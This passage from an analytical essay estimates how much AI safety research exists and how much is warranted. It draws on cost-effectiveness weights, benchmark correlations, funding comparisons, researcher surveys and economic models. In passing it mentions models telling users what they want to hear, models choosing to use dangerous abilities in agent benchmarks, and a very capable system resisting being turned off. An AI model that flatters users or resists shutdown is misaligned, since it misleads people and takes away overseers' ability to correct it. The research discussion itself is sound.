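|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in AI safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
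| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Doctoral student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Scientist on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The Center counts one year of the scientist's work as 84 QARYs. It assumes that the scientist has 10 times the average ability and works on a topic with 10 times the standard relevance, which gives 100 QARYs before small deductions for delay and productivity. The doctoral student gets the same two factors of 10, but has a role weight of 0.1 and is only about half as productive as a researcher at their peak.

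The workshop scores about 170 times as high as the summer course, mostly because it cost less to reach each person. The workshop cost about $200 per participant, and the course about $6,000 per student. Before the Center adjusted for quality, the workshop was already 16 times as cost-effective. The weights for role increased the gap by half, since professors go to workshops, and the weights for ability and relevance then doubled it. Timing nearly quadrupled it again, because undergraduates do most of their research many years later and the 20 percent discount reduces the value of that research.

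So the workshop's high score depends on tiny changes in the work of hundreds of established researchers, and nobody measured those changes. The social event is the extreme case, with 150 QARYs from roughly 310 people, or about half a year of standard safety research each. The Center counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes. A reader who went through the code found that the event had to raise the relevance of the guests' research by about 25 percent, which the reader thought surprising and which is hard to believe. Even if the figure were right, it would be an average for one cheap event, and the Center itself expects social events to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

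### What the unit leaves out

The Center says the QARY assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A law that forced every AI company to test its models would count only for any research it led to. The Center's models also leave out thresholds below which an effort achieves nothing, and interactions between programmes.

The Center calls its inputs "first-pass guesses". Staff and outside practitioners supplied most of them after brief thought, and the Center then adjusted them for consistency. Moderate changes to costs or job prospects had little effect on the student programmes' scores, but changes to relevance had a huge effect. The Center says that a programme's final score could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter.

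Adding up QARYs across topics also treats the topics as substitutes, so that ten more QARYs on robustness can make up for ten fewer on alignment. If a safe system needs both, a large total made up almost entirely of robustness research could still include too little work on alignment.

QARYs are therefore more useful for comparing similar programmes than for measuring a whole field. Estimates for two student programmes share most of the doubtful assumptions, which largely cancel out in a comparison, whereas a total for the field would depend on all of them.

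### The academic contribution

Gavin Leech faced the same problem on a larger scale in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the 2020 essay on academic computer scientists. To estimate how much of their work helps with the control of very advanced systems, Leech added up two kinds of overlap. Some capability research also makes AI safer, as work on robustness to noise does. Some research on the safety of present systems will carry over to later ones:

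$$R = (C \times C_S \times S_L) + (S \times S_L)$$

$R$ is the relevant share of academic AI research. $C$ is the share aimed at capability, and $C_S$ is the part of that share that also helps short-term safety. $S$ is the share aimed at short-term safety, and $S_L$ is the part of that share that also helps in the long term.

Leech admitted that none of these shares is obvious and told readers to put in their own. Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of academic AI research aims at capability and a tenth of that helps short-term safety. Suppose also that 8 percent aims at safety directly, close to safety's share of conference papers in 2026, and that a quarter of all short-term safety work helps in the long term. Capability research and direct safety research would then each contribute 2 percent. With Leech's figure of roughly 100,000 academics, the total of 4 percent is equivalent to 4,000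 people.

Leech considered the next step, an 80 percent discount for indirect work, harsh. The estimate left out industry, every academic field except computer science, and the advantages of universities, such as experienced supervisors and access to government money. As a check, Leech listed nine academic ideas that had helped alignment. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behavior.

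The critic who credited the dedicated field with about 70 percent of the value replied that work with other aims rarely addresses the core problems, and pointed out that Leech's nine ideas spanned two decades. Leech had also named two results from the dedicated field in 2019 that seemed more important than any of the nine. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that came to mind. Another commenter asked how much is lost when researchers choose a relevant topic without the larger danger in mind, and thought it could be anywhere from 10 to 98 percent.

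The table applies different discounts to the same headcounts of 600 dedicated technical researchers and the equivalent of 4,000 academics. It is illustrative because the 4,000 is based on invented shares.

| Discount on academic work | Academic contribution | Total with 600 dedicated researchers | Academic share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 4,200 | 86% |
| 80% (Leech) | 800 | 1,400 | 57% |
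| 94% (close to the critic's 70 percent) | 240 | 840 | 29% |
| 98% | 80 | 680 | 12% |

The total varies sixfold even though the people in the field are the same. Halving the relevant share from 4 to 2 percent would also halve every figure in the second column.

Leech and the critics were arguing mostly about accidental help from people with other aims. Leech also predicted that academia would come to do more safety research on purpose, and it has since done so. About five-sixths of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder. The objection that the researchers are trying to do something else doesn't apply to these papers, which are openly about safety, though their relevance may still be low.

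Indirect help from academic research lowers the priority of AI safety relative to other causes only if AI safety gets more of it than they do. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost every problem gets indirect help from nearby fields. Another commenter said it would be odd to call animal welfare well served just because many academics study animals.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

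Leech's formula gives credit to capability research that also helps safety. But some research done under the name of safety mainly measures or improves general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this is true of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of these scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, zero means there is no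 relation, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
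| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on those benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They say it also happens because people tend to accept whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and because grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work in terms of safety. That incentive is probably stronger now that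 philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing fast.

These results bear on the relevance weights because safety researchers who work on a problem that shrinks as models improve mostly speed up a solution that was coming anyway. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increase as models improve, so the same effort can add more there. Alignment training and scalable oversight, whose benchmark scores tracked capability, make up about 27 percent of the safety papers in the conference count.

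It would be wrong to give those papers zero weight, though, because the correlations compare different models, whereas a safety technique changes a given model. A new training method could make one model much better at following instructions without making it more capable overall, even if more capable models generally follow instructions better. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this for the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. Researchers can fairly use it to compare two techniques on the same model, even though it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across models. But Ren and colleagues add that researchers have often ignored such rules about proper use once a benchmark became popular. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, so their paper isn't an independent check on the Center's relevance weights.

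Later studies suggest that safety and capability are easier to separate in AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, and finds that this choice has little to do with how capable they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to use such abilities, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less inclined than most of the models more capable than it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in ability would predict. That is good evidence that some safety work adds something that capability research does not.

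Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much a safety evaluation depends on the choice of score. One benchmark they examined, R-Judge, has a model read records of what an agent did and decide whether each was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. That measure had a 76 percent correlation with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had only a 16 percent correlation with that test, although the correlation had been 85 percent on the first nine models. Wang and colleagues also found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. No single benchmark score can therefore be used to weight a piece of safety research for quality.

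### When the net weight is near zero or negative

A safety project has a net weight near zero if its results would have appeared at about the same time without it. This can happen because larger models solve the problem, or because companies need the solution to sell their products. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a household robot that has learned only to minimise dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to teach it what its owners want.

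The same example shows how safety work can speed up capability. Once someone solves the robot's alignment problem, companies can sell robots that were previously useless. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that alignment difficulties may hold back capability, because people cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. Removing that obstacle could bring more dangerous systems sooner.

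Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten people spend a year on a safety project, and their results also let companies build dangerous systems one week earlier. If 600 people work on safety, each loses a week of preparation, for a total of about 11.5 researcher-years. The project contributed ten, so its net contribution is slightly negative. If it had brought the systems forward by only a day, the field would have lost 1.6 researcher-years, and the project would have been well worth doing. Few projects can speed up the whole industry by a week, but the most widely used techniques might.

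The QARY calculations don't account for research that makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. When the Center moves a researcher from an irrelevant topic to trojans, it values the old topic at zero. The move does more good than the Center's figures show if the old work had this effect, and less if the new work has it.

Safety research can also do harm through misuse, because a technique that makes a model obey its operator also makes it obey a bad operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this effect as an empirical question and proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of it. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but opposes halting the research, partly because criminals could more easily use models without safeguards. The possibility of misuse lowers a project's weight but does not necessarily make that weight negative.

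The doubt can extend to the whole field. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, considers it unclear whether the AI safety community has done more good than harm. By warning that AI would be powerful, the community may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it, and people close to the community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This doubt will probably remain, because we can't observe what would have happened without those warnings. It matters less for decisions now, because AI's power is already widely known and another safety paper will hardly draw more attention to it.

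### Citations, ratings and adoption

The QARY measures what goes into research. A different approach is to look at what comes out of it.

Citations are the easiest output to count. One participant in the discussion of the Center's model used them to defend valuing a scientist at ten times a new doctoral graduate, arguing that the gap in citations is probably even larger. But citations measure attention from other researchers, who may be following a fashion. Ren and colleagues describe how early work on robustness used measures that controlled for general ability, while later papers increasingly used measures that did not. Citations also miss much of the work that safety organisations publish as reports and blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities,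 and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

Experts can take importance into account when they value research, but they disagree enormously. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) had six researchers spend an hour or two each estimating the relative value of 15 documents. Their answers varied widely, and the same person sometimes gave quite different values when a similar comparison was posed differently. One rater's values spanned about five orders of magnitude. Another's, Leech's, spanned more than twelve, which makes the best document worth more than a trillion times as much as the worst. A follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), had six researchers value nine grants and recommended slower methods for important decisions.

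These raters worked quickly, and some of the documents were hard to compare, so more careful rating might do better. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers, usually has two people score each paper so that it can compare their scores, according to its *Unjournal data update*. A funder can use disagreement between raters to judge how far to trust a score, though raters who agree may still share a mistake.

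Adoption by AI companies is closer to the real goal, because a safeguard that nobody uses prevents no harm. But companies prefer techniques that also improve their products. A method for making chatbots more helpful will spread quickly, while a costly test for deception may not, even if it matters more. Companies also adopt poor measures. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety result, although the test mostly tracks capability and its designers had included it only for comparison. Counting adoption also misses research that persuades a government to act or shows that a popular safeguard doesn't work.

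Expert ratings are probably the best of the three measures for judging relevance, if several people rate each piece of work and publish their disagreements. Adoption is better evidence that a technique works in practice.

### How the weights could be measured

The effect of training programmes should be the easiest part to measure. A randomised trial on existential risk is impossible, but NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who barely won a place on a fellowship with those who barely missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a later difference in their research would mostly reflect the programme. A single fellowship has too few such people, so the analysis would have to pool several years of applicants. For its own models, the Center for AI Safety similarly recommends comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of non-participants.

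The weights for role and ability could come from blind ratings. Several experts would score the same sample of work without knowing who produced it, and the average scores for work by professors, scientists, engineers and students would replace the guessed weights of 10, 1 and 0.1. Teams complicate this, because a professor's name often appears on work that students did.

To measure spillovers, researchers could apply a safety technique to a fixed model and report the change in both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues already recommend reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Recording how soon companies used a technique to build stronger models would help show whether the technique also made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

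Estimating the discount on academic work requires historical evidence. Someone could list the safeguards that companies now use, trace the ideas behind each one, and note whether the people who had those ideas were working on safety at the time. Leech cited a similar exercise for capability, in which perhaps 80 percent of the important insights came from university researchers, and wished for one on alignment. Such a study could show whether a discount of 80 percent or 98 percent is more accurate for problems that researchers have already solved. Leech's critics were mostly worried about unsolved problems, for which the discount will still depend on judgement.

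## What do comparisons with other fields and surveys of researchers show?

Even an accurate quality-adjusted total of AI safety research would need a standard to compare it with. Nobody can observe the optimal amount, so people compare AI safety with what society spends on other dangers, or ask researchers whether it should get more effort.

### Safety budgets in other industries

In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told a Chinese reporter that AI safety research gets far too little money (程, 2026, *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*). Zhang recalled a meeting three years earlier at which a Berkeley professor had asked what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The reporter guessed 95 percent. Zhang replied that nuclear accidents cannot be allowed to happen, since Chernobyl alone had caused decades of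 disaster, and then turned to AI.

Neither of them gave a source for the 95 percent. It was a guess in answer to someone else's question, but a reader could easily mistake it for a statistic. Checking it would require deciding what counts as safety research. Work on a stronger containment building clearly counts, but work on a fuel that lasts longer and is also less likely to melt is harder to classify.

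The nearest figures for AI are much lower than 95 percent. Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted at the main conferences in 2026, and Gan's hypothetical company uses about 9 percent of its research computing power for safety. But a share depends on how much other research an industry does. A young industry that spends 5 percent of a $20 billion research budget on safety spends $1 billion, over ten times as much as an old industry that spends 95 percent of a $100 million budget. The young industry might still need more safety research than that.

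Nuclear power is a fair parallel because one failure can harm people far away who never agreed to the risk. But Zhang himself pointed out that nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, whereas software is hard to track. He also noted that states do most nuclear testing, while many competing companies build advanced AI. These differences make AI harder to supervise, and they are a reason not to copy the nuclear industry's budget.

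Medicines are a closer comparison in one respect, because a company has to test a drug before selling it. But clinical trials check both whether a drug works and whether it does harm. Safety's share of spending would therefore be higher if it included the whole cost of trials than if it included only the work on side effects.

Aviation has become safer partly because investigators study each crash and regulators make airlines and manufacturers fix the cause. The same method can work for small, frequent AI failures, but not for one that causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. More of the research on that danger has to come before the first accident, so a comparison with aviation probably gives too low an estimate of the research AI needs.

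### Linch Zhang's comparison with biological risk

Comparing AI safety with another catastrophic risk avoids some of these problems. In a 2023 online discussion, Linch Zhang asked how much would have to be spent on AI safety before it was no longer more neglected, relative to its importance, than biological threats to humanity's survival. Zhang estimated that quality-adjusted spending on those biological threats was roughly $1 billion a year, and that spending on AI safety was about $300 million in 2022.

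The reasoning follows from the condition for an optimal allocation. Suppose each doubling of spending on a problem always does the same amount of good. The next dollar then does good in proportion to $k/x$, where $x$ is current spending and $k$ combines the problem's importance and tractability. The next dollar does equal good in AI safety ($A$) and biological risk ($B$) when

$$\frac{k_A}{x_A} = \frac{k_B}{x_B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_A = \frac{k_A}{k_B}\, x_B$$

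If AI safety scores 10 times as high as the other field on importance and tractability combined, the two are equally good uses of money once AI safety gets $10 billion a year. If it scores 100 times as high, they are equally good once it gets $100 billion a year.

Linch Zhang also gave a lower threshold for people choosing a career, saying that with the factor of 10, a talented person with a moderate advantage in biology should already choose biology when AI safety gets $1 billion. That threshold is too low. At $1 billion, the next unit of effort still does ten times as much good in AI safety, so the person would have to be ten times as productive in biology to do the same amount of good.

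The inputs are now out of date, and they were rough to begin with. Participants in the discussion reached $300 million by adding up grants, company spending and part of one funder's budget for community building. About $100 million of it came from FTX, which collapsed in 2022. The $1 billion for biology was adjusted for quality but the $300 million was not, so the comparison made AI safety look better funded than it was.

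The AI figure can be updated to $1.8 billion, the forecast for this year in the summer 2026 digest of funders. The table's figure for biological risk remains $1 billion.

| Importance and tractability of AI safety relative to biological risk | AI safety spending at which the next dollar does equal good | Value of the next AI safety dollar, relative to biology, at $300M (2022) | The same at $1.8B (2026) |
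|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | $1B | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | $10B | 33 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | $100B | 330 | 56 |

On these assumptions, the advantage of spending a dollar on AI safety rather than biological risk has shrunk sixfold since 2022. In 2022, someone could have preferred to fund AI safety even if they thought it only a third as important and tractable as biological risk. Today they would need to think it at least 1.8 times as important and tractable as biological risk. Many people concerned about AI do rate it that high, so for them AI safety remains the more neglected field.

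The update is approximate. If half of the $1.8 billion buys relevant research of average quality, the figures in the last column double. Adding the companies' own safety spending would lower them, while accounting for recent growth in biosecurity funding would raise them. The calculation also compares single years, so it leaves out accumulated research. Biologists can draw on decades of work on infectious disease, while AI safety had a budget of a few million dollars as late as 2016.

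If the world spends too little on pandemics, AI safety could match that spending and still get too little. Linch Zhang thought AI safety might be extremely neglected in absolute terms even at $10 billion. Another participant noted that Covid-19 had not changed priorities much, since the US Congress had turned down a fairly good pandemic-prevention plan.

The climate comparison is loose. In the same discussion, one participant said AI safety would stop being neglected when it resembled the global effort on climate change or the American military, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Linch Zhang guessed that the world spends tens of billions a year on reducing climate risk. Climate spending pays for wind farms as well as research, so a fair comparison would use climate research alone, or add to AI safety whatever companies and governments spend on putting safeguards into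 use.

### A wide problem and a narrow count

Most of the billions or trillions of dollars that AI is said to attract pays for things other than research, such as chips, buildings, electricity and sales staff. People often contrast this money with the few hundred people said to work on making AI safe, who are usually specialists in one set of dangers.

Even a comparison of researchers with researchers can mislead if the two groups are counted by different rules. Dividing Leech's 100,000 academic computer scientists by the 600 technical staff at safety organisations gives a ratio of 167 to 1, while comparing counts of conference papers gives about 11 to 1. The second ratio is fairer because every paper is classified by the same rule, though many of the safety papers may have little to do with existential risk.

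The mistake matters most in estimates of marginal return. Suppose, for example, that AI might do 100 units of harm in total, including 20 from people losing control of AI systems. Suppose also that 10,000 researchers work on AI harms of every kind, and 500 of them specialise in loss of control. If each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of a harm, the value of one more researcher is proportional to the harm divided by the number of researchers working on it.

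| | Divided by all 10,000 researchers | Divided by the 500 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| All harm from AI (100 units) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Loss of control only (20 units) | 0.002 | 0.04 |

When the harm and the researchers counted cover the same problem, the ratio is 0.01 for the wide problem and 0.04 for the narrow one. An advocate who divides all the harm by only the specialists gets 0.20, which is 5 to 20 times too high. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by dividing only the narrow danger by everyone who works on reliability or bias, which gives 0.002 and is 5 to 20 times too low.

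Correcting the mismatch does not make AI safety well funded. In the example, the specialists' problem still offers four times as much per researcher as the wider one. But because of the mismatch, the familiar contrast between AI investment and the small number of safety researchers is weak evidence about the size of the shortfall.

### What AI researchers say

AI researchers know the technology better than the public does, and many of them would lose resources if money moved from capability to safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The team wrote to 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses (15 percent). To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random subset of respondents.

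In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,329 people answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70 percent wanted it to have more priority. The survey defined such research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included interpretability, long-term existential risks, mathematical verification of software, and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI. One version of the question also included work on bias, which hardly changed the answers.

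The share of researchers who want AI safety to get more priority has grown. In a similar survey in 2016, it was 47 percent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68 percent, but it used a different definition of AI safety, centred on making systems robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, and warns that this may explain some of the rise. Still, the field grew throughout these years, which alone should have satisfied some of the people who wanted more.

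Grace and colleagues also summarised for respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. About 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

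That last question comes closest to measuring marginal return. Its answers are compatible with the 70 percent if many respondents wanted more work on safety, broadly defined, but not much more on alignment. Those who thought alignment could wait were also answering in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker.

### Who answered

A response rate of 15 percent leaves room for bias. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to participate, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at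 every task. The question on research priority did not require that assumption, but refusals like his could still leave the sample with too many researchers who worry about AI risk.

How large would the tilt have to be? If people who want more safety research were $r$ times as likely to respond as everyone else, an observed 70 percent corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,r}$$

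If supporters were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share is 54 percent, and if they were three times as likely, it is 44 percent. The majority disappears only if supporters were more than 2.3 times as likely to respond. Another reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, discussing its estimates of extinction risk, thought even a twofold effect would be surprising.

Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were 61 percent as likely to take part as the average researcher, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. These gaps are smaller than the bias needed to erase the majority, though opinions might affect participation more than jobs do.

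According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95 percent of those who started reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent. That is good evidence that the extinction estimate did not come from activists. It is weaker evidence about research priority, since AI Impacts did not report the same check for that question. A majority of researchers probably did favor more safety research in 2023, but the exact size of that majority is uncertain.

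Selection bias can be much worse in surveys of specialists. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos to read before polling them. The commenter guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of what other experts believe.

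### How the wording changes the answer

Estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers, and AI Impacts knows of no other survey with such an effect. Still, the result is a reason not to set a research budget by multiplying a survey's probability by the value of humanity's future.

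Asking whether AI safety should get "more" or "less" research avoids relying on tiny probabilities, but someone who wants 10 percent more and someone who wants a hundred times more can give the same answer. Respondents also did not have to say whether the extra effort should come from capability research, medicine or taxpayers.

University College London researchers asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not centre on existential risk. The response rate was only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey by Grace and colleagues. The two surveys' findings can both be right, because a researcher may worry most about false information and also see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In the survey by Grace and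 colleagues, 86 percent thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers who support safety research in general may therefore have work on deepfakes in mind as much as work on loss of control.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent polls show more unease about AI, but most of their questions are about its speed and control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. Opinion has probably shifted, though the questions in the two surveys differed.

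*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call both important, whereas someone setting a budget would have to choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

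These opinions bear on research only indirectly. A government could slow AI down without hiring researchers, and slower progress might even reduce the research needed each year. Other demands do require research. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 86 percent support for a guaranteed off switch, but no one has solved the technical problem of guaranteeing that a switch would work on a very capable system that resists being turned off.

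Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two identically worded polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed. A year later, about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did.

Some surveys ask experts to compare research topics. The answers can help decide how to divide research effort, but not how much is needed in total. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents among the most promising.

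A survey could better estimate the right total amount of safety research by asking AI researchers to divide an imaginary extra $1 billion between safety, capabilities and the best use outside AI, then repeating the question with $10 billion. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show how much more safety research people want, what they would give up for it, and at what point they would rather spend the money on something else.

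## How much would be worth spending by ordinary cost-benefit standards?

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers want more safety research, but they don't show how much more would be worth its cost. Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. Economists who have applied it to the risk of extinction from AI have concluded that hundreds of billions of dollars a year could be worth spending. The best-known of these calculations contains an inconsistency that substantially changes its main result.

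### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects how people trade money for small changes in risk, not how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death.

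Economists estimate the value of preventing a death by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by observing the choices they make about such risks. According to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

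In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person of roughly $85,000. Applying the value to a 1 percent risk is a large extrapolation, because economists usually ask about risks a hundred times smaller.

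Jones supports it with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In earlier work, Jones and two colleagues calculated that people would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

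The comparison is suggestive but weak. Jones notes that the pandemic was relatively short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that Covid-19 plainly killed individuals and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, while both the danger from AI and the remedy are harder to specify. People who stayed at home also protected themselves first, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets no more protection than anyone else.

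Asteroid defence is closer in that respect, and the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) uses it in *Existential AI risk* to see what governments actually pay. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 deaths on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The corresponding benchmark in Jones's work is $7.5 million, because the risk arrives after ten years, when people have less life left. Congress therefore seems to value protection from extinction at about a tenth of the usual rate. Congress may simply spend too little on asteroids, so this doesn't prove that the usual rate is wrong, but it does make the budgets in Jones's paper seem politically unlikely.

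### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person with income $y$, who splits it between consumption $c$ and spending $x$ to reduce the risk of extinction. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Extinction then happens with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. If it doesn't happen, the person lives out a remaining life of value $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

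$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where $u(c)$ is the benefit of consumption now and $\beta$ slightly discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good either way:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

The left side is what the person loses by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the gain from a lower risk of extinction. Multiplying both sides by $x$, dividing by $c\,u'(c)$, and writing $s$ for the share of income spent on safety gives

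$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{elasticity of risk}} \times \underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of remaining life}}$$

The elasticity of risk is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption at today's level. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

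Jones first does a rough sum with numbers he considers low. He assumes an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1 percent, and a risk of 1 percent:

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

Nobody has measured the elasticity, and because the three factors multiply, an estimate ten times smaller would make the answer ten times smaller.

### How the model reaches 15.8 percent

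The rough sum holds the elasticity and the risk fixed, although both change with spending. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-ks}, \qquad k = -T\ln(1-\xi)$$

Income is set to 1 here, so spending equals the share $s$.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
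|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| $\varphi$ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| $\xi$ | Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| $V/u'$ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| $T$ | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

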